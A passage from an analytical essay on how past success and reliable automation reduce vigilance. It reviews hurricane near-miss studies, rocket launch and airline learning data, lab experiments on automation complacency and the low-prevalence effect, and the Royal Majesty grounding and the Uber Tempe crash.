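Choosing to evacuate on a questionnaire has no real consequences, and the results from actual hurricanes are less clear. In 1996, some South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. The unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

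de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, telephoned 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, while forecasters expected Dorian to reach them. It never made landfall in Florida. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey and reported less worry about flooding than during the threat.

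People ought to worry less once a hurricane has gone away, so this result may not be a real-life example of the laboratory effect. To show that the escape made people complacent, the researchers would need to know how worried people had been before Dorian formed, but their first survey began when the storm was already on its way. The sample was also unusual, since only 12 percent of the people contacted took part and about half of the respondents were 65 or older.

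The experiments show that a near miss can cause people to take more risk when little else influences their decisions, but not how large the effect is during a real storm, when people also see television coverage and neighbours packing their cars.

### Learning from failed rocket launches

Organizations have engineers, records and time to think, which people answering questionnaires lack. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used the history of orbital launches to study what organizations learn from success and failure. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned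 from a success. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that the researchers found little significant learning from success, though they allowed that it might occur in other industries.

This sample includes the organizations that never had a famous disaster, which answers the selection objection. But studies of this kind usually predict each outcome from running totals of past successes and past failures, and *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method produces apparent evidence of learning even when there is none.

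To see why, we can divide a launcher's history into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises, so the failure always comes when past successes are highest. In a regression that holds past failures constant, successes will therefore appear to make failure more likely, even if every launch had the same chance of failing. Because the real failure rate never changed, past failures must appear to make failure less likely to offset this effect. The result looks just like that of an organization that grows complacent with success and learns from failure.

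*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this on 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 trials and a 1 percent chance of failure per trial. A sound test would find a statistically significant effect in about 5 percent of the sets, but this one found it in roughly half or more. The problem persisted at higher failure rates, so it may also affect data on rocketry, where about 9 percent of launches failed.

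The same paper then applies the standard method to 41,704 liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. Hospitals seemed to learn from deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when a computer assigned the deaths at random. A better method, which uses only recent outcomes, showed no sign of learning in 111,619 transplants. If anything, a patient whose surgery followed a death was more likely to die within a day, by about 0.7 percentage points from a base rate of about 1.1 percent.

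None of this refutes Madsen and Desai, as the critique acknowledges, because the extra variables in their model may have reduced the bias. Transplants are also a poor model for rocket launches, because a surgical team has little time to change anything before the next patient, while a launch organization may spend a year redesigning a valve. Still, the bias produces the same pattern they reported, and I would not rely on figures like 89 and 34 percent until someone reanalyses the launches with a method that passes the random-data test.

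### Which close calls airlines learn from

Large airlines crash so rarely that they would improve very slowly if they learned only from crashes. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used records from 1990 to 2007 to examine whether American carriers also learn from near misses. The sample included 64 airlines, according to The Enterprise, a Utah business newspaper. The airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger.

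Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that a danger was obvious only if the event fit a category that the industry already recognized and that had caused accidents before. An airline following this pattern will be good at preventing the kinds of crashes that have already happened but poor at noticing new kinds.

An airline that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not it learns anything. This could explain some of the improvement after accidents, but it is harder to see how it would produce improvement after one type of near miss and not the other. The Enterprise cites research finding that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights. No airline could investigate all of those, so it is sensible to concentrate on the types of error that have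 killed people before.

Even a careful count of near misses can be hard to interpret. The Georgetown article gives one month of radar-style surveillance from four airports, recording how often two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
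| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

No taxiing aircraft collided at any of the airports. The article says near collisions were 31 percent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but these counts make them about 11 percent less frequent per interaction. Whichever figure is right, a month without collisions cannot answer the researchers' question of whether an airport with more close calls is more dangerous or has controllers who are better at moving aircraft close together safely.

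### Changed beliefs or constant pressure

People may relax their standards because success has convinced them that the system is safe. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued this in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). In their account, managers become more confident as successes accumulate and start to see the remaining safety margins as waste. They trim the margins a little, and when no harm follows, they take that as a reason to trim again, until they cut too much.

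In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a different account that doesn't depend on people changing their beliefs. He pictured work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements carry the work toward the third boundary, which is the hardest to see. In a system with several layers of protection, someone can disable one layer without any visible effect, so people working on different layers can each take a shortcut that looks harmless and together remove the whole defence.

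The difference affects what an organization should do. If success has changed people's beliefs about the risk, the organization needs to show them what the record does and doesn't prove. If they already know the risk but are short of time, that lesson will only annoy them, and they need more staff or a later deadline.

Accident reports rarely separate the effects of past success from those of schedule pressure, because a program that keeps succeeding usually attracts a tighter schedule. A study could separate them by regularly asking overseers in private how likely they think a failure is, while also counting their checks. If success reduces checking by making failure seem less likely, the estimates should fall before the checks do or at the same time. If pressure is responsible, the checks should fall while the estimates stay the same, and should recover when the deadline is extended. An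 experiment could give some people a long record without failures and others a short one, and put half of each group on a tight schedule.

The evidence so far suggests that both mechanisms operate. In the rover experiments, a paragraph about past luck changed people's choices without any new deadline or budget cut. Linda Ham, by contrast, thought the case for flying after the October 2002 foam strike was poor, yet she had not challenged it at the review. According to Design World, Madsen and colleagues studied anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. They found that recognition of near misses rose when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. That fits Rasmussen's account, although leaders who talk about safety may also be changing what their staff believe.

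### Measured drift and labels applied afterwards

Much of the writing on normalization of deviance applies the term to accidents after they happen. On March 5, 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach, ran through a 14-foot metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a gas station. Madsen and colleagues call this a clear example of normalization of deviance because such approaches had worked before. They may well be right, but showing that landing practice had drifted would require records of the speeds and angles of earlier landings, and evidence that pilots had once treated such an approach as a warning.

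Reviews of the research have not filled this gap. In 2023, Nejc Sedlar and colleagues published a qualitative systematic review of how researchers apply the concept of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. It organizes explanations that others have proposed, such as production pressure and a lack of bad consequences, so it cannot measure how often standards drift or how much danger the drift adds.

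Aviation has at least one large measurement of how often people depart from a written rule. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and "go around" if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that pilots fail to go around in 97 percent of unstable approaches, and calls this failure the leading cause of aircraft running off runways. The figure includes flights that ended safely, so it avoids the selection problem.

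Even so, a figure of 97 percent at one point in time does not show that breaking the rule became normal over time. Pilots may have followed the rule at first and stopped as one unstable approach after another ended safely, or they may have thought it too strict from the day the airlines introduced it. Distinguishing these explanations requires the same count from earlier years and evidence of what pilots believed about the risk in those years.

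## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring reliable automation

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can plant failures and measure exactly how many of them people detect. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how reliable the machine is or how much other work the person has.

### The gauge-monitoring task

Many of these experiments use a flight simulation in which a person does three jobs at once. The person uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switches pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The person also watches four gauges whose pointers move constantly, and presses a key when a pointer starts to move around the wrong part of its scale.

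In the best-known version, a program takes over the gauges. When it detects a malfunction, a red light comes on and the program corrects the fault in four seconds. Sometimes the program misses a malfunction. The green "OK" light then stays on, and the person has ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key. If they don't, the simulation resets the gauge without an alarm, so someone who has stopped looking never learns about the malfunction.

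Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, used this task to test whether people monitor a machine less well when its reliability never changes. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. If Langer was right, people should stay more alert when a machine's performance varies.

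The experimenters gave 24 adults four 30-minute sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions each. For six people, the program caught 14 of the 16 in every block, a reliability of 87.5 percent, which left two for the person. For another six, it caught nine in every block, or 56.25 percent, which left seven. For the remaining 12, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

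The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From the second block onward, people with the constant program detected far fewer failures than people with the varying one. The varying group's detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off, so people had to detect every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the varying group.

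Differences in monitoring skill, attention to the other tasks, or the number of failures to find do not explain these results well. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well in practice, when they watched the gauges without the program. The varying group tracked the target and managed the fuel as well as the constant group did. Before the final shutdown, the program missed 45 malfunctions per person in the varying group and an average of 45 in the constant group (20 for half of its members and 70 for the other half).

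The clear effect in this experiment came from the program's consistency. People whose program missed nearly half of all malfunctions monitored it about as badly as those whose program missed one in eight, though with only six people in each of these groups, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People often cite the experiment as evidence that highly reliable machines make people complacent, which is not quite what it found. Even the better program caught only 87.5 percent of malfunctions, far below what anyone would accept from an autopilot.

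Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported this experiment and a second one, with 40 participants in total. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the program's reliability was constant or varying. The poor monitoring in the first experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. If people had missed failures simply because they had decided to trust the program, they should have missed them in both experiments.

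### One failure in a whole session

Real equipment may fail only once in months, while an overseer who catches seven failures in ten minutes is frequently reminded that automation can fail. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested people with automation that failed just once in a 30-minute session. Many of those who also had to perform tracking and fuel-management tasks missed the failure, and more of them missed it when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning.

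Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied programs that were much closer to perfect and found that people monitored them worse as their reliability rose. This supports a link between high reliability and poor monitoring, which the 1993 experiments had left open.

Experiments at this level of reliability are hard to run, however. If the gauge program were 99.5 percent reliable, it would miss about one malfunction per person over all four sessions. Experimenters would then need nearly 100 people to measure the detection rate to within ten percentage points. Raising the reliability also makes failures rarer, so these experiments cannot easily separate the effect of trusting a good machine from the effect of looking for something rare.

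### Checking a diagnosis that has always been right

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied how people use automated advice that they can accept or reject. Participants oversaw a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to open readings such as a tank level or the flow through a valve. The experimenters recorded every click and had worked out which readings, usually two to four, were enough to confirm or rule out each diagnosis.

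The participants were engineering students who had trained on the system for several hours. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly.

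The students checked less over the two hours, but they cut back fairly sensibly. They opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful and kept opening about 93.5 percent of those they needed. They were more likely to skip a check that took effort. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91.1 percent when they also had to adjust the system and watch its response.

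The aid also did more good than harm. Students who had it got nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults right, compared with about 91 percent for those without it. At these rates, the aid would have to be wrong about one fault in five before its users made as many errors as people working alone. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and the limit might be much lower in a plant where one wrong repair could kill someone.

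In the second experiment, 88 students used the aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either five or 20 correct ones. Half the students had also seen it make a mistake at the start.

| Earlier experience | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mistake by the aid | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

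One early mistake by the aid reduced the share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis from about 20 percent to 4.5 percent. If the early mistake had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so the evidence is moderate. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail also checked more, opening 97.4 percent of the necessary readings compared with 92.0 percent for the others.

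The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave before a wrong one had no significant effect on how many students accepted the wrong one. Fewer accepted it after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the opposite of what gradually growing complacency would produce. Students who had never seen the aid fail checked slightly too little from the start, and their checking did not decline significantly during the session.

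The students' trust in the aid rose while it kept working and fell sharply after a mistake. Students who had seen an early mistake slowly regained their trust as the aid made correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. People's reported trust in a machine is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

These sessions lasted at most two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years. An operator who still remembers the instructor's warning after seeing 20 correct diagnoses in an afternoon may have forgotten it after seeing 5,000 over three years.

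A single mistake made the life-support students more careful, but people watching the worse of the two constant gauge programs stayed inattentive through dozens of failures. This may be because the students could see their mistakes. When a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, whereas a missed gauge malfunction disappeared after ten seconds. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the visibility of the failures. If it is correct, unnoticed failures do little to reduce complacency, however many occur.

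### Looking without noticing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first life-support experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Students who caught the mistake slowed down as soon as the readings stopped matching the diagnosis.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues froze the simulation after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much too low. Only one student had understood the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77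 who rejected the diagnosis, just four failed to recall what they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2007 simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display for their flight management system but still misunderstood what the system was doing. A log of completed checks can therefore overstate how well someone is overseeing a machine, because it records what the person opened but not whether they took in the information.

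### Rare targets are easy to miss

People also miss rare events when no machine is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target object. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes this result and lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, X-rayed baggage, mammograms and photographs of skin.

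Researchers analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen airport luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent.

Professionals also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the later session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since a radiologist in such a session has no waiting list and knows that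 someone will check the answers.

Psychologists describe these errors with two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence they want before saying "yes":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of targets a person finds and F is the share of harmless items they wrongly report. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. d′ is lower when a person can no longer tell targets from harmless items, and c is higher when they have become reluctant to say "yes".

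According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), research has consistently found that when targets become rare, people's criterion changes much more than their sensitivity. They can still recognize a target but want more evidence before reporting one.

This adjustment can be sensible. Suppose a screener misses 7 percent of weapons and wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless bags. If the screener keeps the same sensitivity but raises the criterion for stopping a bag until they miss 30 percent of weapons, they will wrongly stop only about 0.5 percent of harmless bags. Among 1,000 bags, ten of which contain weapons, the screener will miss about two more weapons but make about 45 fewer needless searches. The change is worthwhile if missing a weapon is less than about 20 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, but at an airport it is surely far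 worse than that.

Caruso and colleagues also describe how the effect can depend on feedback. When an experimenter tells people after every picture whether they were right, those looking for rare targets repeatedly hear "correct, nothing there" and become reluctant to report anything. In several recent experiments without feedback, this reluctance disappeared. In some related tasks it reversed, and people who rarely saw a target began to count borderline items as targets. An overseer who repeatedly hears that an alarm was false will therefore probably become more reluctant to report failures, while one who never hears about missed failures might not.

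Some misses happen because people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among L shapes on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10 percent of the screens for some people and on 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the screens, the experimenters asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

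Mind wandering was strongly linked to missed targets in these data, but the evidence that the rarity of targets causes mind wandering is weaker. For screens that contained a target, the best-fitting statistical model included no effect of rarity, even on how often minds wandered. The experimenters also did not control when people's minds wandered, so tiredness could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

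Rushing is not the only reason people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one change helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

The low-prevalence effect means that overseers are more likely to miss a reliable machine's failures, even if they don't trust the machine at all, because the failures are rare. Rarity cannot explain the results of the original gauge experiment, though, because the constant and varying programs missed the same number of malfunctions on average.

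### Complacency as a matter of attention

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two decades of this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency comes mainly from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives more attention to the manual ones and less to the automated one. They saw automation bias as closely related, because many people who follow wrong advice from an automated system have stopped attending to the information that would contradict it.

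This explains why the effect disappeared when people had only gauges to watch, which the older idea of complacency as self-satisfaction does not explain. It also explains how some students could open the right readings without taking them in, since people can look at one thing while thinking about another.

The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and ordinary practice did not remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers detected it less often than they did without the aid. Experience may even increase complacency if it consists of thousands of hours in which the machine did not fail.

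Parasuraman and Manzey described complacency as the result of an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, not of attention alone. This is hard to dispute but also hard to test, because almost any result fits a model that includes all three. A narrower and more useful prediction is that people should monitor worse as their other tasks become more demanding, and should recover when those tasks go away.

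### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

The engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that these experiments had not shown anyone to be complacent, because even a person who checks the automation on the best possible schedule will miss some failures. They argued that people are complacent only if they check less often than that schedule requires.

The gauge task shows the force of this objection. Suppose a person glances at the gauges once every T seconds, and each glance reveals any malfunction in progress. A malfunction lasts ten seconds, so if T is at least ten, the share of failures the person catches is

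10/T

Someone who glances every 12.5 seconds catches 80 percent of the failures, compared with 25 percent for someone who glances every 40 seconds. When the program misses two malfunctions in ten minutes, the first person makes 33 more glances than the second and catches about one more failure. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, whether the extra glances are justified depends on how much each one takes away from the other tasks and how much harm a missed failure does. The experimenters never specified either amount, and they had told people to concentrate on the other two tasks.

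But there are two reasons to doubt that the constant group was following a good schedule. First, people with the varying program caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at anything else, so the constant group could apparently have looked more often with little harm to their other tasks. Second, when the program missed seven malfunctions in every ten minutes, the same 33 extra glances would have let people catch nearly four more failures. People on an optimal schedule would have looked much more often at the worse program, but the two constant groups did not differ significantly.

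A more recent experiment, *Aided decision processes in dynamic events (2025)*, suggests that people's schedules may go wrong because they misjudge how accurate the automation is. Participants watched an unfolding event with help from a decision aid. They largely followed the rules an ideal decision-maker would use, but they relied on their own estimate of the aid's accuracy, which was sometimes wrong. An overseer can therefore choose sensibly how much to check, given what they believe about the machine, and still check too little because that belief is mistaken.

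Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different objection in 2004. They called complacency a "folk model", a familiar label that sounds like an explanation but cannot be proved wrong. An investigator who infers from a missed failure that the pilot was complacent, and then says complacency caused the miss, is reasoning in a circle.

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey answered this objection in 2008 with the method that Manzey and colleagues later reused. They worked out which readings a person needed in order to verify each diagnosis and counted how many of them the person opened. This count measures complacency while the aid is still giving correct advice, so researchers can then check whether people with low counts later make more errors.

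In that experiment, 21 percent of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in a related experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75 percent did. People who accepted the wrong diagnosis had generally not verified the aid's advice properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. The pattern was less clear in the later life-support experiments, where about half of the people who made the error had opened every reading they needed.

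This is a good reply to Dekker and Hollnagel. When researchers measure complacency separately from the errors it is supposed to cause, they can find errors it doesn't explain, which would be impossible if the concept were circular. They have found many, including those of the students who checked everything and were still wrong.

It answers Moray and Inagaki less well. Not every reading a person needs to be certain of a diagnosis is necessarily worth opening. If the aid has been right 20 times and the last check takes a minute of careful adjustment, skipping it may be reasonable, especially if other work is waiting. The participants had clear instructions to check, so they did at least check less than the experimenters had asked. But to show that they checked less than was in their own interest, an experimenter would have to set a penalty for each check and each error, then compare people's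 choices with the schedule of checks that gives the lowest total penalty.

Even a fair measure of checking does not show why a particular person missed something. For example, a computer that highlights suspicious objects on a radar screen may lead an experienced operator to overlook an object it fails to highlight. Alberdi et al. (2009) point out that people often attribute such misses to complacency, and that a designer who accepts this explanation may see complacency as the main risk. But the highlights might have drawn the operator's eyes away from the rest of the screen, in which case telling the operator to trust the computer less would not solve the problem.

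### People who overrule a better machine

Since about 2020, machines that outperform the people checking them have become common, and researchers have begun to worry that people trust them too little. Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey made this argument in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (2025). Onnasch and Manzey had earlier run the life-support experiments on people who trusted an aid too much.

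In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that when a machine is more accurate than a person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. In one lung cancer study, experienced radiologists were right about 60 percent of the time and an AI system about 80 percent. Doctors who worked with the system were less accurate than the system alone. Studies of baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews have found the same pattern.

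The article offers three reasons: people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, they underestimate the machine's accuracy, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's. It presents the first reason as the most important, but the results it describes do not show how much each one contributes.

In *Leaving money on the table (2025)*, 127 people had to decide whether a signal was present, sometimes with a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task, and compared each person's accuracy with the best they could have achieved by combining their own judgment with the aid's. People always fell short of that best accuracy, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They relied on the aid too little in the conditions where it could have helped them most.

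People seem to treat perfect machines very differently from nearly perfect ones. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a fraud-detection task and an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They told some people that the aid was 100 percent reliable, told others that it was 90 or 80 percent reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only the people who believed the aid was 100 percent reliable followed it systematically.

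The same overseer can miss a machine's mistakes and overrule its correct answers, so these findings need not contradict the research on complacency. Suppose a machine gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95 of 100 cases, and a reviewer overrules it in ten. If the machine was wrong in three of those ten cases and right in seven, the reviewer has corrected three mistakes and added seven. The final score is 91, four fewer than the machine would have got alone, and the reviewer has still missed two of the machine's five mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise warn that human overseers can both miss a system's errors and add their own.

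The reviewer may still be worth having if the errors they catch matter more than the ones they introduce. If each mistake the reviewer caught would have cost $1,000, and each correct answer they spoiled cost $100, the reviewer saved $3,000 and lost $700. Most of the experiments on overruling machines score all errors equally, so they show that people reduce accuracy, which does not always mean that they do harm. In a job where the machine's rare mistakes are catastrophic and a needless intervention takes only a few minutes, an overseer who lowers overall accuracy could be doing what the organization needs.

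The tasks also differ. In the experiments on overruling, people usually saw every case and formed their own opinion of it, which they could compare with the machine's answer. In the gauge experiments, people also had to track a target and manage fuel, and they often formed no opinion about the gauges. An overseer with too much else to do is therefore more likely to miss the machine's mistakes, while one who studies every case is more likely to overrule the machine when it is right.

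## Accidents and field studies with automated ships, cars and medical aids

People in the laboratory experiments worked with a machine for a few hours and knew that researchers were testing them, whereas a ship's officer or a driver may use the same equipment for years. Accident investigators can reconstruct how such a person missed a failure, and researchers can film drivers for several weeks to see whether their attention changes.

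### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The grounding injured none of the 1,509 people aboard, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers had believed the ship was 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes.

In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the error to a loose cable that disconnected the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver's antenna about an hour after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from speed and compass heading, and stopped correcting for wind and current. Nobody noticed for about 34 hours. The only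 signs were one second of chirping and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console.

To detect bad position data, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were nearly identical even though both were wrong, so the alarm did not sound.

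The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with it. The ship also carried a separate Loran-C radio-navigation receiver, which apparently worked throughout the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the last day and found that their positions were about a mile apart. But the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

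That evening, the officers missed several more chances to discover the error:

| Time | Cue | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6:45 p.m. | An object appeared on radar where the officers expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes | The chief officer assumed it was that buoy without seeing it; it was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away |
| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
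| About 9:45 p.m. | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| After 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and kept going |
| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veered sharply | The second officer took manual control, five minutes before the grounding |

The second officer later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track". This is close to automation bias, because he trusted the display over what the lookouts could see. A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, the harbour setting.

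The NTSB suggested that the officers may have stopped using two independent sources of position because the GPS had proved reliable for three and a half years. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the second officer very well. The cruise line had hired him on May 1, 1995, and he had been standing watches alone for only three weeks, so he had not seen the three and a half years of reliable GPS. But he had learned the ship's routines from colleagues who relied on it, and a crew can pass on a habit of light checking to a newcomer who never saw the reliable record that led to it. The NTSB did not report how often the officers compared the receivers in earlier years, so it is unknown whether this crew had ever checked more carefully.

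The GPS sometimes lost its signal for a few minutes, which made the map on the radar screen jump and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The officers called this "chopping" and had worked out a way to keep using the map until the signal returned. They had therefore learned to expect a noticeable sign when the GPS failed, but they would not have known about any failure that gave no sign.

The NTSB compared the officers' reliance on the alarm with that of the flight crew in the 1987 Northwest crash at Detroit. Both crews had apparently come to use a backup alarm as their main check.

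### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and in-car video.

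The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and to brake hard after that only if it could still avoid a crash. The car sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

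The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked toward where she had put it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

On her previous pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for the car to cover a third of a mile at 45 mph. Nothing happened, so she, like people who missed a malfunction in the gauge experiments, got no sign that anything was wrong with how she was watching.

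She did respond when the system warned her of an earlier failure. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. It did not alert her to the fatal error until it was too late to act.

The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and she did check the car far too little to catch its failures. Watching television at work was also misconduct, since Uber banned phone use, had taught her the rule and had fired people for breaking it. The video cannot show whether the car's reliability led her to do this. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed her earlier videos, so nobody knows whether she watched the road more closely at first.

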